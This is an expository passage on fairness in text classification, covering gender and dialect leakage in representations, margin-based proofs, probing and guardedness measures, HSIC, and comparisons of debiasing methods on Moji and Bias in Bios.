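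The remaining gaps plausibly arise because the scrubbed biographies still reveal gender. To test this, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. They used the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and took exactly 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each. Half the nurses in this sample were men, so a classifier could not gain anything by guessing that nurses are women. The classifier using the word list was still right 65.5% of the time, and the one using the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

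So women and men in the same occupation have somewhat different biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the two groups may describe themselves differently or may have different specialities. The distinction matters for fairness because only the speciality is part of the job, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The gender classifier gave the most attention to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier gave these words more attention after the researchers deleted the pronouns, which suggests that it used them as substitutes for the pronouns. Attention is only a rough guide to what drives a prediction. The occupation classifier also attended to "women" in occupations where the gap was small or absent, so using gender information does not always produce unequal error rates.

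A further test shows that deleting words from the training data is a weak safeguard. The researchers gave texts that still contained "she" to the recurrent network trained on scrubbed biographies. Although "she" was absent from its training data, this network placed more attention on the word than the network trained on the full text did. The researchers attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which already relate "she" to words that were in the training data.

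Clinical text has a similar problem. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examined summaries that language models wrote from medical records. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could infer a patient's race from these summaries better than chance, although they rarely mentioned race explicitly. The likely clues were other illnesses, medications, social history and patterns of care, and deleting all of those would leave little of the summary.

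### Why a classifier mixes signals it could keep apart

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier may mix group signal with task signal even when the representation keeps them separate and no task information is missing. In their model, the representation splits into two parts, z = [t, g]. The task features t come from the content of the task, and the group features g are those that would change if the group changed. The task features alone are enough to classify every training example correctly.

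The proof concerns a maximum-margin classifier. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary between two labels, and its margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest training example. The maximum-margin classifier has the largest margin of all those that classify the training data correctly. Classification layers usually train on logistic loss instead, but when a flat boundary can separate the labels perfectly, training long enough leads to the same classifier under mild conditions.

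Here is an invented example with four training biographies. Positive values of t indicate a nurse and negative values a surgeon, while g is 1 for women and −1 for men. The last two columns give each biography's distance from the boundary.

| Biography | t | g | Distance using t alone | Distance using t and g equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, weak evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male surgeon, weak evidence | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
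| Male nurse, strong evidence | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Female surgeon, strong evidence | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both classifiers label all four people correctly. The one that uses only t has a margin of 1, and the one that weights t and g equally has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible, so maximum-margin training produces the second.

The mixed classifier can make errors on new people. Suppose a woman and a man are both surgeons whose biographies give only weak evidence of their occupation, so that t = −0.5 for each. The classifier that uses only t labels both correctly. The mixed classifier uses the sign of t + g. This sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, so the classifier labels her a nurse. Its true positive rates therefore differ between male and female surgeons, even though its training accuracy was perfect.

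The example has one woman and one man in each occupation, so gender and occupation are uncorrelated overall. They are correlated only among the two biographies with weak evidence. An encoder can therefore mix group signal with task signal even when each combination of group and label has the same number of examples.

The general proof starts from the best classifier that uses task features alone, w·t, and shows how to improve its margin. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and scale the weights w so that y(w·t) equals 1 for the training examples nearest the boundary and exceeds 1 for all others. Now suppose that group features predict the label on those nearest examples. That is, there is a direction u of length 1 for which y(u·g) is positive on each of them. Mix in a little of this direction:

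c(z) = α(w·t) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)(u·g), with α slightly below 1

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. The square root keeps the total length of the weights unchanged, so whichever classifier has the larger minimum value of y·c(z) has the larger margin. For one of the nearest examples, this value is

α + ‖w‖√(1 − α²) × y(u·g)

If α = 1 − ε, the first term falls by ε, but the second term rises by roughly √(2ε) times a positive constant. For small ε, √(2ε) is much larger than ε. For example, when ε = 0.0002, it is 0.02, a hundred times as large. Mixing in a small enough amount of group features therefore moves all the nearest examples away from the boundary.

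The remaining examples may move closer to the decision boundary, because group features can push them toward the wrong class. But they started farther away, so a small enough change keeps their values above 1. The mixed classifier therefore has a larger margin than the best classifier without group features, so the maximum-margin classifier must give group features some weight.

The same proof, with t and g exchanged, applies to a probe, a classifier that predicts the group from the representation. Suppose g reveals everyone's gender perfectly, but among the people whose gender is hardest to detect, the women are nurses and the men are surgeons. A maximum-margin probe for gender will then give weight to nursing and surgery as well. The direction it finds mixes gender with occupation, so removal methods that rely on probes can also destroy task information.

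Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse. When the reliable signal is a single number, the classifier uses the other features only if they predict the label on the nearest examples. A dataset may or may not meet this condition. In their experiments, a language model fine-tuned to detect contradictions between sentences relied partly on negation words such as "nobody". But in an artificial task where sentence length was correlated with the label, ordinary training produced no measurable reliance on length.

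The theory also assumes a fixed encoder and a linear classifier, so the proof does not exactly describe full fine-tuning, which changes the encoder too. But it does show that a classifier can use the group even when the representation is clean and the task features are perfectly informative.

### Two causal accounts of the same data

Kumar and colleagues' model also assumes that someone knows which features belong to the task and which to the group. The features in real vectors aren't labeled this way, and a feature can belong to both. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease whose symptoms differ between groups. A representation containing only symptoms would still reveal the group.

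More data of the same kind would not settle which signals are unfair. Hardt and colleagues show this with two invented scenarios, which are easiest to follow as loan examples. In both, A is a person's group (1 or −1), and Y is 1 if the person repays and −1 if they default. The groups are the same size, and about 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay.

In the profiling scenario, the lender knows two features of each applicant. X1 reveals only the applicant's group, A, as the language spoken at home might. X2 is a financial record that depends on whether the applicant is someone who repays, Y, and is related to the group only through Y. Formally, X1 = A, and X2 equals Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The most accurate score is R = X1 + X2, which raises or lowers each applicant's record according to their group. A score that used only X2 would satisfy equalised odds.

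In the wealth scenario, the group A influences an applicant's wealth X3, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is R = X3. This score violates equalised odds, although it does not seem directly discriminatory, since two equally wealthy applicants get the same score whatever their group. Correcting the violation requires subtracting the group, which gives X3 − A.

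Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that both scenarios produce exactly the same joint distribution of A, Y and R. In each, the chance of repayment for an applicant with score R is

P(Y = 1 | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2R))

An applicant from group 1 with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying. In the profiling scenario, her own record is −0.5, which points towards default, and her group adds 1. In the wealth scenario, her wealth is 0.5 and her group adds nothing. The lender's table of groups, scores and repayments looks the same in both scenarios.

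The equalised odds correction also gives her the same score, −0.5, in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, this restores her own record. In the wealth scenario, it marks her down for belonging to a wealthier group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Even seeing all the features would not show which scenario holds, because X3 = X1 + X2 is consistent with both. One has to know what the features mean and how they arose.

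Biographies pose the same difficulty. A classifier trained on the texts and labels learns that "women's health" helps predict "physician", whether because the phrase names a speciality or because it reveals gender. Choosing equalised odds determines which signal to remove, but the justification has to come from outside the data.

### Unfair predictions without any skew

Both scenarios involve a correlation between group and label, but removing that correlation does not always solve the problem. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) prove that the best possible predictor can violate demographic parity even when the label and the group are independent, because the input may reveal the label more clearly for one group.

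Their counterexample has a single input, x = min(y, s), where the label y and the group s are independent and each is 0 or 1. The input is 1 only if both are 1. For example, suppose y = 1 means that a tweet is happy, s = 1 means that it is in Standard American English (SAE), and an encoder recognises happy words only in that dialect. Half the tweets in each dialect are happy. The encoder outputs 1 for happy SAE tweets and 0 for everything else, including happy tweets in African American English (AAE).

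The tweet is certainly happy when x = 1 and has a one-third chance of being happy when x = 0. Locatello and colleagues consider a predictor that gives each label with its true probability given x. It calls two thirds of the SAE tweets happy but only one third of the AAE tweets. A predictor that always picks the more probable label does even worse, recognising every happy SAE tweet and no happy AAE tweet. The disparity arises because x lacks the information needed to identify the happy AAE tweets, not because either predictor has learned a stereotype.

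The researchers caution that this is a worst case, and that there may be no representation of such an input that allows predictions to be both accurate and fair. They therefore tested 12,600 trained image encoders on seven datasets in which factors such as an object's shape and colour were independent. For each encoder, they trained classifiers to predict one factor and measured how much the distribution of predictions shifted when another factor changed. The average shift reached 15 to 25 percentage points on five of the seven datasets.

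Encoders that stored different factors in different parts of the vector generally had smaller shifts. This separation could help because, if the label is independent of the group and each has its own part of the vector, the group part contains no information about the label and the best predictor can ignore it. This is consistent with the result from Kumar and colleagues, whose classifier learns from a finite training set in which label and group are correlated on the hardest examples. Text datasets such as Bias in Bios lack the independence that the argument needs, so clean separation may help less with them. The experiments also used images with a few known factors, which are much simpler than biographies.

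### Whether more capable models separate the signals

One could argue that weak models cause these problems. A better encoder would recognise happy words in every dialect and find evidence of surgery that a word list would miss in a biography. Group membership would then add less, because fewer cases would be uncertain. Locatello and colleagues found some support for this. When they picked the most accurate of many classifiers for the same task, it was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

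The reply is weaker where the text leaves real uncertainty about the label. In the profiling scenario, the most accurate score includes the group, so a better predictor would make fuller use of it. A more capable model can reduce the uncertainty, but a correlated group signal can still help it predict the label in the cases that remain uncertain.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 recent open language models, with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters, on 30,000 Bias in Bios biographies without training them on the task. It measured the gap between the distributions of occupations that each model predicted for women and for men. Among three of the smaller models, accuracy and the size of the gap showed no simple relationship. Qwen2.5-0.5B was the most accurate of the three, at 47.1%, but also had the largest gap, 28.3 percentage points. SmolLM2-1.7B had the smallest gap,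 13.3 points, with 28.7% accuracy. SmolLM2-360M was the least accurate, at 13.9%, and had a gap of 24.3 points.

Because this gap measures demographic parity, even a perfect classifier would have a gap of around 18 points or more on data with the same mix of occupations as the training set. In that set, nurses, dietitians, models, teachers, journalists and physicians together account for about 37% of the women and 19% of the men. SmolLM2-1.7B's gap of 13.3 points reflects its many errors more than any success in ignoring gender.

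True positive rates are more informative here. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.1, a language model from Meta, on a reduced version of Bias in Bios. Without a fairness method, the model had 72.4% accuracy and a GAP of 0.285. The BERT-based classifier that Shen and colleagues trained on the full dataset had a GAP of about 0.15. The comparison is loose, because Llama-3.1 wasn't trained on the task and a smaller test set makes chance differences larger. But it gives no sign that a newer model removes the gap by itself.

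Studies of the models' internal workings also find the signals mixed. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared two kinds of gender knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister", while stereotypical gender is an association, as in "nurse". They looked for the smallest set of connections in each network that reproduced at least 80% of its behaviour on a task. In Llama, the connections they found for stereotypical gender were enough to fully reproduce the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun.

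Veloso and Schütze then switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotypical predictions. The average probability of a stereotypical answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but that of a correct factual answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. The smaller loss of factual knowledge suggests that the overlap is only partial. They note that they tested only relatively small models, so it is unclear how far the largest ones separate stereotypes from factual knowledge.

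Later training can change a model's output about gender without removing the associations it learned in pretraining. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) prompted language models at successive stages of training to write about people with given occupations. The stages after pretraining made the models describe more of these people as women across occupations, but the occupational stereotypes from pretraining persisted.

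A model can also contain a group signal even when its outputs look fair. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found directions in several open models' internal vectors that represent a user's expertise. Altering these directions changed the models' answers and hiring decisions. A user's gender, race or socioeconomic status shifted the representation of expertise even in cases where the outputs showed no disparity between groups.

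## Measuring how much a representation reveals about the group

Researchers usually look for a group signal in a representation by training a probe to predict the group from it. The probe's accuracy is the leakage.

### Training a probe

Later studies of Moji and Bias in Bios follow Elazar and Goldberg's procedure. Researchers train a text classifier on its task, freeze its weights and run texts through the encoder to collect their vectors. They then train a probe to predict the group from the vectors of one set of texts and test it on the vectors of another. An attribute has leaked if the probe is more accurate than always guessing the larger group, which is right 50% of the time in Moji and 54% in Bias in Bios.

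Elazar and Goldberg trained a network directly to recognise dialect, and it was right 83.9% of the time on balanced tweets. A probe recovered the dialect 64.5% of the time from an encoder trained only for sentiment, and 71.5% of the time from one trained to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. Dialect was uncorrelated with both task labels in the training data, so the encoders had stored it even though it could not help predict those labels.

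The result also depends on where in the network the vector comes from. In *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2021) applied a linear probe to a plainly trained Moji classifier. The probe recovered the dialect 85.8% of the time from the last hidden vector and 71.0% from the output scores.

### Why the result is a lower bound

If one probe fails to recover the group, a better one may still succeed. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen and colleagues tried nine probe designs on the same vectors. On Moji, the linear probe reached 84.8% and the eight nonlinear networks reached between 87.0% and 87.9%. On Bias in Bios, the linear probe reached 96.6% and the nonlinear networks about 98%. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train several nonlinear probes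 and report the best result. This gives a tighter lower bound on how much the representation reveals, but an untried probe might still recover more.

Linear and nonlinear probes can disagree far more than this. Suppose a representation has two entries, and the texts form four equally large clusters.

| Position of cluster | Group |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Women |
| (−1, −1) | Women |
| (1, −1) | Men |
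| (−1, 1) | Men |

Both groups have the same average vector, (0, 0). A linear probe trained on logistic loss, the usual choice, therefore gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But a small nonlinear network can learn the rule "a woman if both entries have the same sign", which is always right.

Real vectors can behave similarly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) took representations of face photographs and applied a method that equalises the groups' average vectors. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who lacks it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new photographs, linear probes averaged about 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, and nonlinear probes averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

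### What it means for an attribute to be guarded

*Null It Out* calls an attribute guarded against a class of probes if no probe in that class predicts it better than guessing the majority group. If the class contains all linear probes, the attribute is linearly guarded.

Accuracy is a coarse measure of how much a representation reveals about the group. About 85% of the surgeons in Bias in Bios are men. A phrase that raises the probability that a surgeon is a woman from 15% to 40% is informative, but the best guess is still "man", so accuracy does not change. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method that He and colleagues applied, instead defines a representation as linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the group can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss. With two groups, this is equivalent to both groups having the same average vector.

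The four clusters meet the loss-based definition but not the accuracy-based one. A linear classifier that separates the cluster at (1, 1) from the rest and labels everyone in the rest a man classifies three of the four clusters correctly.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, measure the information that a class V of probes can extract:

I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z)

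The first term is the lowest average log loss that a probe in V can reach without the representation, and the second is the lowest it can reach with it. For two groups of equal size, the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.7 bits, linear probes can extract 0.3 bits. The attribute counts as guarded if this difference is below a chosen small value ε. In the four-cluster example, the difference is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for a class that includes the same-sign rule.

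A linear classifier's predictions can reveal the group even when the representation is linearly guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a classifier with four labels can give each cluster its own label, and the predicted label then reveals the group completely. An occupation classifier has 28 labels, which is more than enough for this to happen. They also prove that a classifier with two labels cannot reveal the group in this way, but the proof requires a stricter, accuracy-like form of guarding that the four clusters would fail.

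### A clean representation can still reveal the group

Suppose an encoder for Moji outputs only the true sentiment of a tweet, 1 for happy and 0 for sad. A probe can still predict dialect from this output on the skewed training set, because happy AAE tweets and sad SAE tweets each make up 40% of the data. If the probe guesses AAE for happy tweets and SAE for sad ones, it is right 80% of the time. On the balanced test set, the same probe is right 50% of the time. Parikh and colleagues note that whether a group is decodable depends on the evaluation data as well as the model.

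In general, the best probe for a representation that reveals only the label guesses the most common group for each label. Its accuracy is

Σ_y max_a P(Y = y, A = a)

For Moji's training set, this is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For the Bias in Bios training set, it is 63%, calculated from the counts that Shen and colleagues publish, so the true occupation alone raises a probe's accuracy nine points above the majority-class rate. Their nonlinear probes reached 98%, far more than occupation can explain.

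When both labels and both groups are equally common, the formula gives what Kumar and colleagues call the predictive correlation, κ, which is the share of examples in which label and group match as the skew predicts. A probe can still predict the group with accuracy up to κ from a clean representation that retains the task label. But they warn that a probe accuracy of κ does not show that a representation is clean. For example, a vector might contain no information about sentiment, only a clue to dialect that is right for 80% of tweets. A probe would again score 80% on the training distribution, but it would also score 80% on the balanced test set.

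Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probes on balanced data, even when the encoder had learned from skewed data, so the probes could not use sentiment to predict dialect. Dialect leakage from the sentiment encoder was 73.5% after skewed training and 64.5% after balanced training, so the skew made dialect itself easier to recover.

Balancing only the test set can hide leakage. Suppose a vector contains the true sentiment and an independent dialect clue that is right 60% of the time. On Moji's skewed training set, sentiment predicts dialect much better than the clue does, so the best probe predicts dialect from sentiment alone and scores 50% on the balanced test set. A probe trained on balanced data would use the clue and score 60%. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* trained its probes on the skewed set, so its leakage figures may be too low.

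### Subtracting what the label reveals

When balanced data are not available, another option is to measure how much the label itself reveals about the group and subtract it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) did this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* for classifiers that recognise objects in photographs of people. They randomly corrupted the true object labels until these were as inaccurate as the classifier, then predicted the person's gender from the corrupted labels and, separately, from the classifier's output scores. The predictions were correct 60.5% of the time with the corrupted labels and 70.5% of the time with the scores.

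The researchers then selected photographs so that each object appeared about equally often with women and men. The figures fell to 52.9% and 63.2%, but the difference between them remained just as large. The researchers suggest that unlabelled content is responsible, such as children, who appear in photographs of cooking and more often alongside women. However, the comparison somewhat favours the scores, because a score is more detailed than a yes-or-no label.

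*Conditional probing* (2021) compares two probes that both receive a baseline, which can be the task label. In that case, one probe receives the label and a vector of zeros, and the other receives the label and the representation. The reduction in loss from the first probe to the second measures what the representation reveals about the group beyond what the label reveals.

If a probe predicts the sensitive attribute better than the task label alone does, the representation must reveal something beyond the label. He and colleagues show that a lower score does not rule this out, by testing probes separately within each task label. They examined representations of chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task label and the presence of a chest tube as the sensitive attribute. The diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After they equalised the groups' average vectors, the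 best probe reached only 0.804. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still reached 0.771, where a representation that revealed only the diagnosis would give 0.5.

The fairness criterion determines which of the two measurements to use. Leakage across all texts corresponds to demographic parity, and leakage within each label corresponds to equalised odds.

### Whether the classifier uses what the encoder stores

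A probe shows that information is available in the vector, but the classification layer may give it no weight. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of mixed-tense pairs. A probe recovered tense from new sentences about equally well for both groups of models. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

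Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on the full dataset starting from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 82.5% starting from pretrained ones. A text classifier can likewise inherit information about gender or dialect that it doesn't use in its decisions.

### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues measure use through the classifier's errors. They divide the test texts into four cells, one for each combination of label and group. The minority cells are the combinations that are rare in the training data, in Moji happy SAE and sad AAE tweets, and a classifier that relies on dialect will do badly there. The spuriousness score compares it with a clean classifier, one that does not use the group:

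spuriousness = |1 − Acc(minority cells) / Acc_clean(minority cells)|

They train the clean classifier on examples from only one group, such as AAE tweets, so dialect is constant and cannot help predict sentiment.

Shen and colleagues' plainly trained Moji classifier has an accuracy of 72.3% and a fairness score of 61.2. If its errors are symmetrical between the two labels, it is right on 91.7% of the examples in the majority cells and 52.9% of those in the minority cells. If a clean classifier is right on 75% of the minority examples, the plainly trained classifier's score on this measure is |1 − 0.529/0.75| = 0.29. A retrained classifier that was right on 72% of them would score 0.04.

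Kumar and colleagues checked the score on artificial texts in which they could change the unwanted feature directly and see how much the prediction changed. The score had a correlation of 0.83 with the size of that change.

The score can still be misleading. A weak classifier that correctly classified 55% of the examples in every cell would score 0.27 without relying on dialect at all, so researchers also need to report accuracy in the majority cells. A clean classifier trained only on AAE may also misclassify SAE text, which would lower the standard of comparison.

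### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between representation and group without training a probe. Akbari and colleagues build it from covariance. A linear measure adds the squared covariances between the entries of the vector and the group, and it misses the four clusters because their group averages are equal. HSIC also adds squared covariances, but first applies a large family of smooth nonlinear functions to both variables.

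Nobody has to construct these functions, because the calculation needs only a similarity, called a kernel, between each pair of texts:

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

Here n is the number of texts and K holds the similarities between their representations. L can contain 1 for two texts from the same group and 0 otherwise. The matrix H subtracts the averages. *FairSplit* (2026), a method for fair classification, uses a Gaussian kernel for the representations. In its basic form, this kernel defines similarity as exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖²/2σ²), where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

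When the two groups are the same size, the formula reduces to the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between them, divided by four. In the four-cluster example with σ = 1, these averages are 0.509 and 0.135, so HSIC is 0.093. With the ordinary dot product as the similarity, both averages are zero, so HSIC is also zero.

For a broad family of kernels that includes the Gaussian, the true HSIC is zero only if representation and group are independent, according to *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). When the true HSIC is zero, no probe could beat the majority-class rate. Values above zero are harder to interpret because they depend on the kernel and the scale of the vectors, which is why normalised versions exist. Multiplying every coordinate in the example by ten leaves the information unchanged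 but raises HSIC from 0.093 to 0.125.

HSIC also counts dependence that arises only through the label. If an encoder outputs only the true sentiment, and the similarity is 1 for two tweets with the same sentiment and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 0.09 on Moji's skewed training set and 0 on its balanced test set. To exclude the label's contribution, a researcher has to balance the data or calculate HSIC separately within each label.

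## Whether hiding the group makes predictions fair

Many methods for fair text classification try to remove group information from the representation. Shen and colleagues attribute this approach to the assumption that fair representations naturally lead to fairer classifiers. A classifier that cannot tell women's biographies from men's cannot treat the two groups differently. Perfect hiding therefore guarantees demographic parity, but it does not guarantee equal opportunity, which most studies of text measure, and few methods hide the group perfectly.

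### Two guarantees

Parikh and colleagues match two kinds of independence to two fairness criteria. In the first kind, the representation Z is independent of the group A, so each vector z is equally common in both groups. Let h(z) be the probability that the classifier predicts label 1 for vector z. Its share of positive predictions in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ_z h(z) × P(Z = z | A = a)

The first factor is the same for both groups because the classifier receives only z. The second is the same because Z is independent of A. The two groups therefore have equal shares of positive predictions, which is demographic parity. The proof fails if the classifier also receives the group or uses a different threshold for each group.

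In the second kind, Z is independent of A among texts with the same label. The same argument then works within each label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Σ_z h(z) × P(Z = z | A = a, Y = y)

Neither factor depends on the group, so the true positive rates are equal and so are the false positive rates. This is equalised odds.

Neither guarantee holds in reverse. A classifier can have equal rates even when its vectors reveal the group, for example if it gives no weight to the entries that reveal it.

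Because demographic parity and equalised odds conflict when base rates differ, no useful representation can then meet both conditions.

### Why balanced data seemed to give every criterion at once

Elazar and Goldberg argued in an appendix that hiding the group from every probe would guarantee demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity together. This was plausible for their data because the tweets in each dialect were split evenly between the two labels, so the base rates were equal and the criteria did not conflict.

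However, criteria that can hold together do not always do so. When both base rates are 50%, demographic parity requires only that

TPR of group 0 + FPR of group 0 = TPR of group 1 + FPR of group 1

These equal sums do not imply equal true positive rates, although the appendix concludes that they do. Suppose an encoder outputs the true sentiment of every SAE tweet but a coin flip for every AAE tweet. The output is 1 for half the tweets in each dialect, so no probe can recover the dialect from it, and a classifier that copies the output satisfies demographic parity. But this classifier correctly labels every happy SAE tweet and only half of the happy AAE tweets. The sums are equal because it also labels half of the sad AAE tweets as happy.

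A probe restricted to happy tweets would detect the problem, because every happy tweet with an output of 0 would be in AAE. So even with balanced data, equalised odds requires the output to be independent of the group within each label.

### Experiments on census data and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. None of the data are text. The task in the Adult dataset is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The task in the Dutch census is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, which is closer to the Bias in Bios task. The groups in both datasets are women and men.

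The researchers made the base rates more unequal by removing half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. This left 6% of women and 31% of men as high earners in Adult, and 20% of women and 62% of men with high-level occupations in the Dutch data. They then used Fair Normalizing Flows to reshape the data until the groups' distributions roughly matched, either overall or within each label.

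The table gives averages over three training runs. Task AUROC measures how well the classifier does its own task, and probe AUROC is the best result from several probes that predict sex. Random guessing gives 0.5 for both. Oedema here means fluid in the lungs.

| Data and condition | Task AUROC | Probe AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
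| Adult, independence overall | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, independence within labels | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, independence overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, independence within labels | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Oedema, ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, independence overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
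| Oedema, independence within labels | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On Adult, hiding sex overall cut the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the equalised odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered the task AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. On the Dutch dataset, hiding sex raised the equalised odds gap more, from 0.05 with the ordinary classifier to 0.31.

The unequal base rates cause the damage. Few women in the Dutch data have high-level occupations, so the two distributions can match only if many women without such jobs receive the same vectors as men who have them. This can make the group easier to detect among people with the same label. In a dataset on credit card defaults in Taiwan, the best probe's score for detecting sex among such people rose from 0.62 to 0.69 after the researchers hid sex overall.

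Hiding the group overall widened the odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed it on COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, and on both X-ray tasks. The X-ray encoders still kept some information about sex, and the amount they kept seems to affect the gap. For oedema, the odds gap was 0.02 at a medium setting of the method and 0.05 at the strongest. Moderate removal may discard information about sex that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, while stronger removal starts to force equal rates of diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier methods for hiding the group improved fairness because they hid it incompletely.

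The Adult result also depends on the threshold. The researchers chose each threshold to separate positive from negative examples as well as possible, which gave a threshold of about 0.17 for the hidden-sex classifier. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its odds gap was only 0.06, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary classifier. But much of the gap disappeared because the hidden-sex classifier labeled very few people of either sex as high earners, and so missed most of the actual high earners.

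### What independence within labels costs

Independence within labels gave better results than independence overall, though the evidence is less consistent than the table suggests. The paper's main results give an odds gap of 0.08 on Adult, but its list of individual runs gives 0.41 to 0.48 for what should be the same experiment. On the Dutch data, the individual runs give 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.03, which is no improvement on ordinary training but far below the 0.31 from hiding sex overall. The gain was clearest on the X-ray data, where the odds gap for oedema fell from 0.10 to 0.02 with almost no loss of AUROC.

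Hiding the group can widen the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions that are correct. In the Dutch data, this gap between the sexes was 0.27 after ordinary training, 0.34 with independence within labels and 0.63 with independence overall.

Independence within labels can also hide real differences between people who share a label. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group, where the encoder must give the same vectors to patients whose illness differs in severity. Similarly, if the female surgeons in a dataset of biographies were mostly children's surgeons and the male surgeons were mostly heart surgeons, the encoder would have to hide the speciality or give a children's surgeon the same vector as a heart surgeon. This would not harm predictions of "surgeon", but a recruiter could not use the vectors to find a heart surgeon.

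A developer who cares only about the predictions can constrain the score instead of the whole vector. On the Dutch data, making the score independent of sex gave an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 when the whole vector was made independent. The odds gap was still 0.26, because the conflict between the criteria remained. Equalising only the average score within each label did not reduce the odds gap, which stayed between 0.05 and 0.08. Two groups can have the same average score but different shares of people above the threshold.

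### When base rates change after training

An encoder that outputs only a tweet's true sentiment reveals nothing about dialect on Moji's balanced test set, so it satisfies both criteria there. On the skewed training set, it has a parity gap of 0.60, but its true and false positive rates are still equal across dialects.

Parikh and colleagues prove more generally that if only the base rates change, and texts from each combination of group and label look the same as before, independence within labels still holds, but independence overall usually does not. To test this, they trained on data with equal base rates and evaluated on data with increasingly unequal ones. With independence overall, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With independence within labels, the odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

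This matters for a recruiter whose applicants have a different gender balance from the training data. But the proof's assumption is hard to meet, because a new pool of female surgeons may also write different biographies.

### Eight classifiers on Moji and Bias in Bios

Shen and colleagues ran the main comparison on text. They trained one classifier without any fairness method and seven that each used one, repeated each five times, and measured fairness with the score based on GAP.

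Four of the seven methods try to hide the group. INLP removes directions in the vector that linear probes can use to detect the group, and adversarial training penalises the encoder when a second network can detect it. Two contrastive methods mix the groups' vectors together, either across all texts or within each label. FairBatch and EO-GLB instead adjust training to make errors more equal across groups. Gate gives the classifier the group label and trains it on balanced data.

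| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji leakage | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
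| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Gate | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

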